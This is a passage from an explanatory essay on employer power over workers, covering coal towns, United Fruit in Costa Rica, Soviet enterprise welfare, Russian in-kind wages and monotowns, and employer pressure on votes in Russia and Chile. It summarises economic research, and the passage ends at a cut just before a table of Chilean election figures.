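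Economists have often replied that an employer's authority is an illusion because the worker agreed to the terms and can quit. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer has no more power over a worker than a customer has over a grocer, since the employer and the customer can only stop doing business with them. Tyler Cowen, responding to Anderson in the same book, added that firms compete for workers partly by treating them well, and that some restrictions protect other employees. Anderson answers that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. A ruler may show restraint because people can leave, but those who stay still have no say in how they are ruled.

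The coal towns fit her description closely. A coal company could put a miner's family out of their home or have a deputy turn away their guests, powers that a customer doesn't have over a grocer. Miners' freedom to quit had helped keep store prices down, but it was little use against a ban on unions because neighbouring mines had the same ban.

Thousands of Mingo County miners joined the union when organisers arrived, at the risk of losing their homes. The operators maintained that their miners had accepted the ban willingly, and that some had come to the county to get away from the union. That was probably true of some miners. The operators blamed false promises and intimidation for the number who joined. These may explain part of it, but it is hard to believe they explain most of it, since the union kept many of its members through months in tents.

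Pullman's workers had a large city nearby and could have rented outside the town, so the case that they consented to the company's terms is stronger. However, many had accepted their jobs and homes in better times, and by 1894 leaving meant looking for work during a depression. Taking a job in 1890 did not mean agreeing to a 25 percent pay cut with the same rent. Quitting was a poor substitute for a say in how the company shared its losses, and the company refused to negotiate.

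Neither argument fits Minamata well. The fishing families had no contract with Chisso, so they had never consented to anything and had no job to quit. Leaving would have meant giving up their living from the sea. But Chisso did not govern them in Anderson's sense, since it gave them no orders. It harmed them, and people who depended on the company helped keep the plant running.

The case also raises a problem for Anderson's preferred remedy of giving workers a say in how firms are run. Minamata's labour unions and elected assembly had a voice in November 1959, and they used it to ask the governor to let the discharge continue.

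## Why did some dominant employers build good schools and hospitals?

Employers with this much power did not always leave people poorer. The United Fruit Company, an American banana exporter, was the only employer on its land in Costa Rica and required its workers to live there. It gave them free housing, hospitals and primary schools, and their households were better off than households just outside its land. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020), in *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, argue that the company provided these largely because its workers could leave.

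### The concession and its border

In 1884 Costa Rica's government granted the American contractor Minor Keith a large area of undeveloped land in return for completing a railway to the Caribbean coast. About 5,000 workers died building it. Keith had planted bananas beside the track to feed the workers, and found that he could export the fruit. The United Fruit Company, founded in 1899, came to hold about 9 percent of the country. In 1950 it accounted for 58 percent of Costa Rica's exports, and it stayed until 1984.

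A typical farm needed about 150 workers year-round. They lived in a camp on the farm, usually in barracks around a football field, with a company shop and often a school. The historian Harpelle, whom Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten quote, wrote that a typical resident was probably born in the company hospital and, if he could afford it, expected to be carried to his burial in the company railway's funeral car. The company discouraged people from coming and going, partly because it feared malaria.

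The company had picked flat, low ground that suited bananas, so comparing its land with the rest of Costa Rica would be a poor measure of its effect. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten instead studied a stretch of border that the company had not chosen. A 1904 decree settled a dispute over the concession's limits by returning an area north of the Reventazón River to the state, and the law prohibited anyone from selling it back to the company. The new border roughly followed the river, but because expropriation was expensive, the government kept plots that crossed the river whole and assigned each to one side of the border.

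The land on the two sides was very similar, with an average elevation of 38.6 metres inside the concession and 38.2 metres outside. There was also little earlier settlement to confuse the comparison, since the 1864 census counted only 545 people on the entire Caribbean coast.

The study compared nearly 9,000 households within five kilometres of this border, using the censuses of 1973, 1984, 2000 and 2011. In simplified form, it estimated

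outcome = γ × inside + f(location) + controls + error

"Inside" equals 1 for a household on company or former company land and 0 for any other. The term f(location) allows living conditions to change gradually with latitude and longitude, and the controls include household size, slope and census year. γ is the sudden change in living conditions at the border. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If nothing else changes abruptly at the border, the company is the most likely cause of the difference.

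### How much better off the company's households were

Most of the censuses did not record income, so the study counted a household as poor if it fell short on at least one of four basic needs: housing, sanitation, schooling, and the ability to buy what it needed. It judged the last mainly from the number of earners and their education. In 1973, households inside the border were 29 percent less likely to be poor than those outside. Across all four censuses, the poverty rate was 12.4 percentage points lower inside, in a sample where 48 percent of households were poor.

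By 2011, 56 percent of the 1973 poverty gap had closed, but poverty had also become rarer on both sides of the border. *Supplement to "Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development"* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022) also reports results for every stretch of border where the land on the two sides was alike. In this wider sample, poverty fell from 71 percent in 1973 to 36 percent in 2011, so a gap that stayed the same in proportion would have halved in percentage points. The estimated gap barely narrowed, from 10.2 points to 9.5, although the 1973 figure is imprecise. In both samples, the former company land was still better off in 2011, 27 years after the company left.

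In the supplement, the economists tested the main result by moving the border two or four kilometres in either direction. The difference disappeared, as it should if the real border mattered. They also compared only households on company land north of the river with households on other land south of it. The results were similar to the main one, so the river itself is unlikely to explain the difference. They combined the censuses with household surveys and estimated that income per person was 9.6 percent higher on company land.

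The people who moved to the company's regions seem to have started with less than migrants to other parts of Costa Rica, which is evidence against the idea that the company attracted people who would have done well anywhere. In the 1927 census, they were about 10 percentage points less likely to own property and about 5 points less likely to be able to read. In 1973, households just outside the border were less poor than those in other rural areas nearby, which suggests that the company didn't make its neighbours poorer, though this comparison covers only 494 households.

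### Why the company spent so much

Hospitals were useful to the company because its workers caught tropical diseases. It had three by 1942, and treated employees in return for a compulsory 2 percent deduction from their pay. Between 1907 and 1917, it spent more than twice as much per patient on employees and their families as on outsiders.

A banana company's reasons for paying for schools are less obvious. By 1955 it had built 62 primary schools in Costa Rica, and from 1947 to 1963 it spent an average of 23 percent more per pupil than the government did. Among people who had not migrated, those on company land had about 0.2 more years of schooling and were 4.8 percentage points more likely to have finished primary school. They were no more likely to have finished secondary school, which the company did not directly provide and which children reached when they were old enough to work.

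The company's reports suggest that it wanted to stop families from leaving. It employed less than 5 percent of Costa Rica's workers on average, and its main competitors for farm labour were coffee growers, who paid well at harvest time. In 1923 its medical department quoted a superintendent's estimate that labourers stayed in his division less than two months on average. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten mention turnover of up to 100 percent a year, close to the rate in American coal mines at about the same time.

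The 1925 report recommended attractive camps, gardens, schools and entertainment for married men's families. The stated reason was that "we must take an interest in our people" if the company hoped to keep them. Spending rose in the mid-1920s, and in 1929 a farm superintendent wrote that the old labour shortages had stopped. These reports are fairly good evidence of motive, even though the company published them, because a firm that only wanted to look generous would hardly have stressed its need to keep workers. They are weaker evidence that the schools made people stay, since other things also changed in the 1920s.

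If competition for workers drove the spending, company districts near good coffee land should have done better. Local wages are an unreliable measure of that competition, because the company's spending might have raised them. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten instead used slope, temperature and elevation to predict how much of the surrounding farmland would be planted with coffee. An increase of one percentage point in this predicted share was associated with a poverty rate 2.8 points lower in company districts in 2000 and 2011. They call the calculation "heroic" and treat it as suggestive. Coffee land could also have helped nearby districts in other ways, such as by providing jobs after the company left.

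### Why a monopsonist might pay in schools

To estimate the company's effect on the whole country, the 2020 paper uses a model in which people choose where to live and work. The value of living in a place is

W = (A/L)^a × (w/P)^α

where A/L is the stock of amenities per person, such as schools and hospitals, and w/P is the wage adjusted for prices. The exponents measure how much people care about each. The company can therefore keep a worker who is thinking of leaving for a coffee farm either by raising his wage or by improving his children's school.

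People also differ in where they would like to live, and moving is costly. The share of people from place i who choose place j is

(W_j / λ_ij)^θ ÷ Σ_n (W_n / λ_in)^θ

where λ is the cost of moving and the sum covers every place they could choose, including home. The number θ measures how strongly people respond to differences between places. Suppose there are only two places, equally good, and moving between them is free. Half the people choose the company's. If the company then makes life there 10 percent worse, its share falls to 37 percent at the paper's estimate of θ, which is 5.11. It has lost about a quarter of its workers. With θ half as large, it would keep 43 percent and lose only about an eighth, so it would have much less reason to treat them well.

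The model also compares what the company would do as the region's only employer with what would happen if employers there had to compete for labour. The figures below are changes in the company's region relative to a Costa Rica without the company.

| | Company as sole employer | Competitive labour market |
|---|---|---|
| Amenities | +38.1% | +11.2% |
| Wages | −7.8% | +14.9% |
| Workers' welfare | +22.9% | +19.1% |

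A sole employer pays lower wages than a firm that competes for workers, but provides many more amenities. A raise helps the company only by attracting and keeping workers, while a hospital also makes them more productive. Suppose a clinic costs $10 a month per worker, is worth $10 to him, and prevents $3 of lost work. For the company, the clinic is $3 cheaper than a $10 raise that would be as effective at keeping him. A firm with competitors nearby has less reason to build the clinic, because its healthier workers may leave to work for those competitors. Coal companies with unusually good sanitation also paid slightly lower wages, though they had to compete with other mines.

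In the model, workers are better off under the sole employer only because amenities are assumed to raise productivity. Without that assumption, they are better off when employers compete. The wage figures also come from the model and do not measure what the company's payroll would have been in a competitive market.

The 2020 paper estimates that the company raised welfare in Costa Rica as a whole by the equivalent of a 2.9 percent increase in consumption. It also estimates that the company would have lowered welfare by 6 percent if workers had been half as mobile, because they would have had less chance of finding something better and the company could have offered them less. The abstract of the final article, Méndez and Van Patten (2022), *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, in *Econometrica*, omits these percentages and makes the more limited claim that the company's investment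 efforts "increase with worker mobility". The direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size, which depends on assumptions about how people choose where to live and what they value.

The benefit also depended on the government being unable to afford similar schools and hospitals itself. Costa Rica collected about 13 percent of national income in tax. If it had been able to collect 19 percent, close to what rich countries collected at the time, the company would have reduced welfare by 1.9 percent, according to the 2020 model.

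### Where workers could not leave

Most studies of other dominant employers have found that they left places poorer. Dell's 2010 study of the mita, which forced communities in colonial Peru to send men to work in the mines, found lasting harm to development. Lowes and Montero's 2016 study found the same in the Congo, where concession companies forced villagers to collect rubber. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, who cite both studies, suggest that these producers had little reason to build schools or clinics because their workers could not leave.

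This explanation fits their model, but the cases differ in much more than mobility. The rubber companies used extreme violence, which can damage a society for generations whatever the companies spend on schools. In an exception among studies of forced labour, Dell and Olken found that Javanese villages forced to grow sugar under Dutch rule are better off today, apparently because the sugar factories brought other industry. Forced labour may therefore leave a place richer, though that does not justify how employers treated the workers.

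A closer comparison is within Costa Rica, where Black Costa Ricans, who lived mainly near the Caribbean coast, faced restrictions that kept them from moving to the Pacific side. In the 2000 and 2011 censuses, households on former company land had 0.21 fewer unmet basic needs than neighbouring households outside it. For households with a Black member, the advantage was only 0.04, according to Méndez and Van Patten's supplement. This difference is consistent with the company doing less for people who found it harder to leave. But discrimination could have had the same effect in other ways, and the censuses did not record ethnicity while the company was there.

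United Fruit could also have tried to stop its Costa Rican workers from leaving. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten think politics made this difficult. Costa Rica had relatively strong democratic institutions, and its elite included coffee growers who needed workers to be free to come for the harvest. In Colombia, where the company also operated, soldiers prevented workers from forming unions or leaving the plantations around Santa Marta and Ciénaga. Those cities are now among the country's poorest. In Guatemala and Honduras the company became "a state within a state", in the words of Visualizing the Americas' *The Dispossession of Smallholders*. Evidence from Costa Rica is therefore a poor guide to what the company did where governments were weaker or more willing to help it control workers.

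### Comfort and control

The study measures living standards, and its census data do not show whether residents could criticise the company, organise or take part freely in politics. In *Proceso productivo y control del trabajo en las plantaciones bananeras del Pacífico*, Hernández Rodríguez and Cerdas Albertazzi describe how employers on Costa Rica's Pacific coast developed several methods of social control between 1938 and 1970, and how workers resisted them.

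Managers saw advantages in a settled workforce beyond lower recruitment costs. The company's 1922 medical report said that people in stable communities "can be kept under more strict control". The passage was about health precautions, but a family that stayed for the school was also easier to supervise in other ways.

Organised protest seems to have done little to win those services. Most of the company's early spending came before Costa Rica's 1940s labour code gave unions legal status, and the union that banana workers formed at Quepos in 1949 had only 104 members three years later. A strike on the Pacific coast in 1953 collapsed without winning anything, and another in 1955 won minor concessions, mostly better housing.

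## What happened when Soviet enterprises supplied housing, childcare and health care?

Like United Fruit, Soviet factories used housing and childcare to attract and keep workers. Their managers had less freedom to compete on wages, because the state set a pay rate for each grade of each job. Managers could still add bonuses, and Heinrich (2025), in *The Generosity of Social Welfare Programmes in the Soviet Union*, notes that neighbouring enterprises sometimes paid different rates for the same work. But flats and nursery places were scarce, so a manager who could offer either had a large advantage.

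Soviet planners provided welfare through factories partly because official ideology favoured replacing money wages with free or subsidised services. Planners controlled both, so they could give workers less of one and more of the other. Investment also went to industry first, and factories had building materials, trucks and labour that city councils lacked, so they became the main builders of public housing.

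Health care also came to favor industrial workers. In 1929 the health ministry proposed a five-year plan that distributed medical care mainly by need, but trade unions and insurance officials wanted industrial workers to come first. In 1930 the government purged the ministry, and factory clinics began to replace regional hospitals.

By 1980 enterprises and other workplaces owned about three quarters of the public housing in Soviet cities. Rents had stayed below 5 percent of average income since the late 1930s, and covered only about a third of the cost of running the buildings.

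### Who got a flat, and who got a holiday

Management and the factory's trade union committee usually drew up the housing list together. Flats were supposed to go to the families who needed them most, but in practice enterprises put their own employees first, and people whose work mattered to industry could move up the list or get extra space. Factories in favoured sectors such as defence could build better flats, and some families bypassed the list through connections or bribes.

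The union committee handled many of the other benefits. Soviet unions had administered sick pay and rest homes since 1933, and the government expected them to use these benefits to strengthen labour discipline as well as to help people. Madison's *The Role of the Trade Union Committees in the Administration of Welfare* describes the 1977 sick-pay rules. For an ordinary illness, a worker with less than three years of unbroken employment got half pay, and one with eight years got full pay, or half if they had not joined the union. Union members with three children qualified for full pay at once, but if an employer dismissed them for repeated indiscipline, they had to work another eight years to get it back.

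Unpaid union delegates, about one for every 47 members, visited people who were off sick. They fetched medicine, found childcare, and sometimes did the shopping and cleaning. They also checked whether the patient was really ill, had been drunk when injured, or was ignoring the doctor's orders, and the union could refuse sick pay based on their reports. Patients had little privacy. In 1976 a man named Zaitsev complained in a national newspaper that several co-workers had to sign a sick note before the factory would pay, so they might learn that he had been treated for venereal disease or in a psychiatric clinic.

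The committee also handed out places in sanatoriums and rest homes and arranged children's summer camps. In 1974 the camps took 9.8 million children, about 22 percent of all schoolchildren. The unions could offer places for adults to fewer than a tenth of their members each year, so most workers had to hope the committee would choose them.

### Queues, permits and the freedom to change jobs

A family could join the queue for a flat only if it had less than five square metres of living space per person, and it might then wait ten years. Under a 1937 law, tenants of enterprise housing had to move out if they quit or if the enterprise dismissed them for indiscipline. The law tied housing to the job, as coal companies did, but the Soviet authorities seldom evicted people without rehousing them. The threat of eviction was therefore weaker than in the coal towns, where a company could give tenants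 five days' notice.

For many workers, the queue for a flat was probably the stronger tie. Someone who moved to another factory after waiting eight years generally lost credit for those years. Workers therefore had more to lose by leaving with each year they waited, even though they had not yet received a flat.

Moving to another city was harder still. Each citizen's internal passport gave the right to live in only one place. Moscow factories short of workers could bring in outsiders under a quota, but these workers lived in hostels and had to keep the job to keep their residence permit. Families with state flats could swap them, sometimes through a chain of exchanges across several cities. This let people move without much money, but someone had to want to go the other way, which made it hard to leave a bleak mining town for Moscow.

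Even so, Soviet workers changed jobs often. Quitting without permission was illegal between 1940 and 1956, but in the late 1960s and 1970s roughly a fifth of industrial workers left their jobs each year, either by choice or after dismissal for indiscipline. Many were young and lived in hostels, so they had no flat to lose and could look for a factory with a shorter housing queue.

They could do this because almost every factory was short of workers. The Hungarian economist János Kornai traced such shortages to how planned economies treated enterprises. Managers had to meet output targets, and the state usually covered their losses, so they had little reason to economise on labour. They kept spare workers for the rush at the end of each month, when the factory had to make up for earlier shortfalls. A dismissed worker could soon find another job, while the manager might struggle to find a replacement.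 Managers therefore tolerated a good deal of lateness and drinking, and built more flats to keep their workers.

In terms of the earlier inequality, Soviet workers had a high exit cost but also a good outside option, at least for work. The outside option gave them some protection against a bad manager but almost none against the state, which owned all the factories and issued the permits. Coal miners had faced a similar limit when every nonunion mine within reach banned the union.

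Chinese state factories supplied the same benefits, but China had no labour shortage. In *Communist Neo-Traditionalism* (1986), based largely on interviews with emigrants in Hong Kong, the sociologist Andrew Walder described the factories as a system of "organized dependence". Workers relied on their work unit, or *danwei*, for housing, medical care and pensions. They also depended politically on its party branch and management, and personally on supervisors who could recommend them for a raise or a flat. Few workers moved, because cities had more workers than jobs, the state assigned people to work units, and a transfer needed official approval. Walder thought this made them more dependent on their employers than Soviet workers were. Supervisors rewarded loyal activists, and other workers cultivated personal ties with people who could help them.

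### How much enterprises spent

Estimates of what Russian enterprises spent on benefits vary widely. Commander and Jackman suggested in *Providing social benefits in Russia* (1993) that benefits might amount to 35 percent of labour costs. *Social Benefits in Russian Enterprises* gives about 14 percent of the wage bill for 1993, or around 20 percent in industry. For the same year, Freinkman and Starodubrovskaya put the figure at 17 percent, or 22 percent in industry.

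The estimates differ partly because benefit spending is measured against different totals. Suppose a firm pays 100 roubles in wages, 31 in payroll tax and 17 in benefits. Its benefits equal 17 percent of wages but only 13 percent of wages and payroll tax combined. Freinkman and Starodubrovskaya report both figures, and the 35 percent estimate looks even higher beside the lower one. They thought the highest estimates came from surveys of too few enterprises, so they relied on national statistics covering firms that employed about 85 percent of all workers.

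National statistics also contained errors. Many firms sold goods to workers cheaply or paid them through barter, and did not record the full cost. They usually left out depreciation and the rent they could have charged for their buildings. A tax on high wages also gave managers a reason to record benefits as production costs. Some firms overreported, since social spending could reduce their taxes. A factory that heated its workshops and its workers' flats from the same boiler might not know how much heat the flats had used. Freinkman and Starodubrovskaya thought underreporting was the larger problem, but doubted that the true total exceeded 4 percent of national income.

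Valuing the benefits at market prices could give a much higher figure. According to *Russian Federation*, a data page on the cost of social benefits, state firms in mid-1994 reported spending only about a quarter as much per employee as newly founded private firms on a comparable set of benefits. The new firms had to pay closer to the market price, so if their benefits were no better, the state firms' benefits were worth about four times their recorded cost. This is a crude upper estimate, because the new firms' benefits may well have been better. It still suggests why a worker could lose far more by leaving than the employer recorded spending.

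Enterprises also paid for a large share of the country's public services. *Social Benefits in Russian Enterprises* estimates that they contributed at least a quarter of all spending on housing, health, education and culture in 1993. Freinkman and Starodubrovskaya found that enterprises spent a little over 25 percent as much as the government did on social services and housing, which would be only about a fifth of the two combined.

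### Why cities did not want the housing

As the Soviet economy broke up, enterprises lost much of their business, and by mid-1994 industrial firms were running at about half of their 1990–91 capacity. Yet *Russian Enterprises' Provision of Social Benefits* reports that the share offering no benefits rose only from 5 to 7 percent. More than two thirds of industrial firms still provided childcare and health facilities. But Freinkman and Starodubrovskaya found that social spending, adjusted for inflation, was 30 percent lower in 1993 and 1994 than in 1992.

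Kindergartens were among the more vulnerable services. Managers considered kindergartens, housing and dormitories a heavy burden, and clinics and sports grounds less of one. Privatised firms were supposed to keep kindergartens open, but many closed them or used the buildings commercially.

The government wanted enterprises to hand housing over to municipalities within six months of privatisation. Many cities resisted. In the World Bank's survey of 24 enterprises, local authorities were trying to delay or stop the transfer in about 60 percent of cases. Tenants' rents and utility charges covered barely 18 percent of the cost of housing in mid-1994, so a city that accepted a block of flats would have to find the rest of the money. It could not easily raise rents, because wages had been set low on the assumption that housing was almost free.

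Enterprises also had reasons to delay. They could deduct social spending from a local turnover tax and from their profit tax, and in eight of the eleven cities that Freinkman and Starodubrovskaya examined, they could benefit twice from the same expense. Most managers said they wanted to give up their firms' housing, but only one of the 24 planned to stop providing social services entirely, and three planned to add new ones. Some managers felt a duty to their workers. In a 1997 survey of managers at 142 firms, 51 percent said they kept social facilities to retain workers, and 37 percent cited Soviet tradition.

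Enterprises sometimes kept control over flats after transferring them to the city. Some factories kept the boilers that heated the town, charged high prices for heat, and sent residents less of it when the factories needed more for production. In monotowns, the Russian term for towns dominated by one enterprise, the council often had no staff who could run a school or hospital, so the government kept sending the money for these services to the factory. This also made a failing factory hard to close, because its creditors could not push it into bankruptcy without endangering services for the whole town.

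Where governments cut off support more abruptly, people lost services faster. Under Kyrgyzstan's strict economic programme, enterprises closed most of their social facilities except housing. Russia's slower approach spared many people that shock, but it kept them dependent on firms that no longer needed all of them.

### Pay that would not cover the move

Only about 1 percent of Russians moved between regions each year, down from 4 or 5 percent before the transition, even though work was much easier to find in some regions than in others. In 1997 the Ryazan region had 48 unemployed people for every vacancy, while Moscow, barely 200 kilometres from the city of Ryazan, had one.

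Over the same years, more firms began paying workers in goods. In one survey of 200 firms, 3 percent did so in 1991 and 27 percent in 1998. Workers received food, their factory's own products, and sometimes manure. Friebel and Guriev (2005) argue in *Attaching Workers Through In-kind Payments* that these payments helped keep workers from moving away. Moving from Ryazan to Moscow cost between half a year's and a full year's Moscow wages, mostly for rent and registration. People had to pay this in advance, and workers could not save for it with wages paid in goods.

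The model has two periods and a town with N identical employers. In the first period, a worker and a firm agree on pay in cash or in kind. In the second, a better job may turn up in a distant city, but the worker must pay a moving cost T before taking it. Workers who were paid in kind have already consumed their pay, so only those who were paid in cash can afford to move.

Every job in the model ends after the first period, and firms must then find workers again. An employer that pays in kind therefore cannot count on keeping a particular worker. It gains only because more people remain in town, which makes its vacancies easier to fill, and the other employers gain as much as it does. The firm and the worker will choose payment in kind if

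(1/N) × (R/2) × β′ > (w − T) − (R/2) × γ

R is what a worker produces locally. Firms and workers split it equally, so R/2 is both the local wage and the firm's profit on each worker. β′ is the number of extra jobs that local firms fill when one more person stays, γ is that person's chance of finding a local job, and w is the wage in the city. The left side is one employer's share of the gain from keeping the worker in town, and the right side is what the worker loses by being unable to leave.

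Suppose R is 100, so the local wage is 50. A worker who stays has an 80 percent chance of finding a job, so can expect 40. The city job is worth 50 after the cost of moving, so being stuck in town leaves the worker 10 worse off. If keeping one more person in town fills an extra half a job on average, local employers together gain 25. A sole employer could compensate the worker for the lost 10 and still profit. Two employers would gain 12.50 each, so either could also afford the compensation. With three, each would gain only 8.33, and would do better to pay cash and hope that the others kept people in town. Payment in kind would then disappear, even though the three firms together would gain more than the worker lost.

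The March 2005 draft makes the stronger assumption that the city job pays more, after moving costs, than the worker's entire local output (100 in this example). The inequality could then never hold, even for a sole employer, because no local firm could gain enough to offset what the worker gave up. The argument does work for less attractive city jobs, as long as they are better than what the worker can expect at home.

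Whether payment in kind harms the workers who receive it depends on their bargaining power. In the 2005 version, firms compensate these workers with slightly higher pay, and the losers are the unemployed and self-employed, who face more competition for local jobs. *Why Russian Workers Do Not Move* (Friebel and Guriev, 1999) had concluded that firms could trap workers without compensating them. *Should I Stay or Can I Go?* (Friebel and Guriev, 2000) also warned of exploitation. The earlier versions seem to better describe the situation of workers whose factory offered them manure as pay or nothing.

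To test the theory, the economists used a survey of the same homes in 38 Russian communities in the winters of 1995–96 and 1996–97. They looked at 3,819 people who had jobs when first surveyed, and measured how concentrated each labour market was by the share of workers at its four largest employers. An increase of 29 percentage points in that share (one standard deviation) reduced the chance that a person had moved by 3.6 points and raised the chance of receiving pay in kind by at least 3 points.

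The measure of moving was poor because interviewers counted anyone they could not find as having moved, including some people who had died or no longer wanted to take part. By this measure, 17 percent of people had moved. When Friebel and Guriev removed missing people who had not said they planned to move, the share fell to 4 percent. The estimated effect of concentration also fell, to about one percentage point, which is still about a quarter of that share.

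The 1999 abstract states that workers paid in kind were 19 percent less likely to move than those paid in cash. If the share of movers was anywhere near 17 percent, this must be a relative reduction, equal to about 3 percentage points. The figure does not appear in the abstract of Friebel and Guriev's published 2005 article. The 2005 draft describes the effect of payment in kind as negative and significant in almost all of its tests, but emphasises a different result, the 3.6-point effect of concentration. The 19 percent is therefore best treated as an early estimate.

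The evidence that people moved less from towns with few employers is stronger than the evidence that payment in kind was the reason. When the economists tested employer concentration and payment in kind together, concentration still had a separate effect. Late wages and company benefits may account for some of that effect. Wages were also 12 to 15 percent lower where concentration was one standard deviation higher, which would have made it harder to save, although the main results allow for differences in income.

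Later research supports the idea that many people stayed because they lacked cash. Guriev and Vakulenko (2013), in *Breaking out of poverty traps*, studied movement between Russian regions from 1995 to 2010. In the 1990s, people in many poor regions wanted to leave but could not afford to. By the end of the 2000s this barrier had mostly gone, which Guriev and Vakulenko (2015) attribute to economic growth and better access to finance. They also found that when incomes rose in the poorest regions, more people left, which suggests that most of them had not been staying by choice.

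### When the plant stopped in Pikalyovo

In 1993, Commander and Jackman asked who would look after the residents of a company town if the company stopped operating. In 2009, the people of Pikalyovo, a single-industry town of about 22,000 east of St Petersburg, found that nobody had clear responsibility for them.

The town had grown up around a single Soviet complex that made alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and used the leftovers to make cement, soda and potash. Privatisation split the complex among three owners. The plants still depended on one another, but the owners could not agree on prices. When demand fell in the financial crisis of 2008, production stopped, and thousands of people lost their jobs or went unpaid. In May 2009 the town also lost its hot water, because the heating plant, which belonged to the alumina works, had not paid for its gas.

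Residents forced their way into a meeting at the mayor's office, but the mayor did not control the plants or the gas. On 2 June several hundred people blocked the main road nearby, causing a huge traffic jam. Two days later Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, flew in with television cameras, accused the owners of greed, and made the billionaire Oleg Deripaska sign a supply agreement. Workers received their overdue wages almost at once, and the plants restarted.

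Leaving would have been difficult for many of them. By then most Russians could own their flats, because the government had let tenants take ownership for free. That removed the threat of losing a home along with a job, but a flat in a town with no working factory was worth very little. Fishback had made the same point about houses beside isolated American mines.

Protest worked in Pikalyovo, at least for a time, because the prime minister chose to intervene. He could not visit all of Russia's more than 300 monotowns, and the residents of Pikalyovo gained no right to be consulted in the owners' next dispute.

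## Can an employer turn dependence into votes?

Residents of a Russian monotown depended on one enterprise, and many of these enterprises depended on the state. Officials could therefore reach voters through their employers at election time. A secretly recorded video from 2011 shows the mayor of Novokuznetsk, an industrial city in Siberia, addressing the directors of the city's largest enterprises shortly before a parliamentary election. He asked them to encourage their workers to vote for United Russia, the ruling party, and told them what to say. He said the directors should carry out the election properly "so it won't be painful or uncomfortable", but named no penalty for refusing.

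In *Political Machines at Work* (2014), the political scientists Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi describe the video and measure how common such pressure was. They surveyed managers at 922 firms in 15 regional capitals around the time of the election. Twenty-four percent said they had allowed some political activity at work, such as endorsing a party, handing out campaign material or lending a candidate a room. Some of this activity was mild, and workers may not have felt threatened by it.

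They also added questions to a national survey of 1,600 adults later that December. Among those with jobs, 25 percent said their employer had tried to influence whether they voted, and 11 percent said it had tried to influence which party they chose. Pressure to vote was most common among federal government employees, at 37 percent, but 22 percent of workers in private firms reported it.

### Getting honest answers

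Workers might not tell an interviewer that their boss had threatened them, so Frye and colleagues used a list experiment, which estimates how many people would give a sensitive answer without revealing which people gave it. Interviewers showed one randomly chosen group a list of three things that might affect their job security, benefits or income in 2012: their own performance, the Russian economy, and trade with China. A second group saw the same list with a fourth item, their decision to vote in the parliamentary election. Both groups said only how many items applied to them.

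The average answer was 1.76 in the first group and 1.91 in the second. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the three shared items should have added about the same amount to each average. The difference of 0.15 therefore suggests that about 15 percent of people counted the fourth item.

This estimate is imprecise, as the reported significance level implies that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 27 percent. Some people may also have meant that the election would affect their pay through the economy, not that their boss would punish them. The estimate is still better evidence of coercion than the managers' answers, because it concerns what workers thought they could lose.

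### From the state to the firm to the worker

Officials had the most influence over firms that needed their goodwill. State-owned firms had a 38 percent chance of allowing political activity at work, compared with 14 percent for other firms. Firms that sold to the state were 16 percentage points more likely to allow it, and firms that had received government support were about 8 points more likely. Firms in heavy industry were 20 points more likely to allow it than firms in trade and services. A steelworks cannot move to another region to escape a hostile governor, so it has a high exit cost of its own.

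Large firms were also more likely to take part. A firm with 600 employees was more than twice as likely as a firm with ten, probably because one bus or one meeting can reach many voters.

Managers had the most influence over workers who relied on the firm for more than a wage. Firms that provided benefits such as day care, housing subsidies or extra medical insurance were 8 percentage points more likely to allow political activity than firms that provided none. In the survey of workers, those in monotowns had an estimated 41 percent chance of having been pressed to vote by an employer, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. Income made no clear difference, which suggests that dependence on the employer mattered more than poverty.

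These comparisons do not prove that dependence caused the pressure. A manager who wants to please officials might both seek state contracts and campaign for the ruling party. Monotown workers were also especially likely to work for state-owned firms, and the survey could not fully separate the effect of working in a monotown from that of state ownership. But Frye and colleagues asked about government support that firms had received in 2010 and 2011, largely before the campaign, so the support is less likely to have been a reward for campaigning.

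Managers who supported United Russia were also more likely to mobilise their workers. Electricity companies seldom did so, although they could not move their power stations and had good reason to fear the state. Frye and colleagues think this was because Anatoly Chubais, a liberal politician who ran the state electricity monopoly until 2008, had appointed regional directors who shared his views.

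*Hitting Them With Carrots* (Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi 2018, *British Journal of Political Science*) examined intimidation more directly, using survey experiments and citizens' reports of violations in the 2011–12 elections. The evidence was consistent with the paper's argument that intimidation is more likely where employers have more leverage and buying votes is expensive. Employers with less leverage seemed more likely to add monitoring. An employer in a monotown may therefore have less need to check on its workers, because the fear of losing a job there is enough.

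### Chile's landlords

Before 1958, landlords in Chile used similar dependence to control votes. Many large estates had *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived there, often for generations. They were usually better off than migrant labourers, so the threat of expulsion was powerful. Landlords could also question anyone who visited a worker's home, much as American coal companies controlled who could visit their tenants.

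Chile had formally ended open voting in 1925, but each party still printed its own ballots. A worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot. Landlords often gave their workers ballots for the landlord's preferred party and took the workers to the polling station. Because only literate people could vote, some landlords taught workers to sign their names so that they could register.

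The economists Baland and Robinson (2011), in *The Political Value of Land*, give a simple condition for when a landlord can control a worker's vote without paying him more:

R ≥ p + v

R is how much more the worker earns on the estate than he could on his own, p is what a party would pay for his vote, and v is how much he values voting for the party he prefers. Suppose R is 20, p is 5 and v is 6. If the worker left, he would gain 11 from being free to use his vote as he liked but lose 20 in earnings, so he stays and votes as he is told. The model leaves out the cost of moving, which would strengthen the landlord's threat.

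In the model, landlords already pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, because landlords cannot watch them all day and a worker with a good job to lose will work harder. Landlords therefore did not have to create R to buy votes. The threat of dismissal that keeps a worker working can also make him vote for the landlord's party. The miner in the earlier example gave up union meetings for the same reason, to keep a job that was better than his alternatives.

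Buying votes through landlords was also cheaper for the parties. In the example, a right-wing party would have to pay an independent left-wing voter 5 to match the left's offer and another 6 to make up for voting against his views, or 11 in total. It could get the vote of a worker with the same views by paying his landlord 5. Russian officials may have turned to employers for a similar reason, since a manager can threaten a worker's job, while a party activist usually has to offer a gift.

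### What changed when the ballot became secret

In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot that listed every party, so a landlord could no longer tell how a worker had voted. If landlords had been controlling votes, right-wing parties should have lost most support in places with many *inquilinos*. Provincial figures from Baland and Robinson show this pattern by the next parliamentary election:

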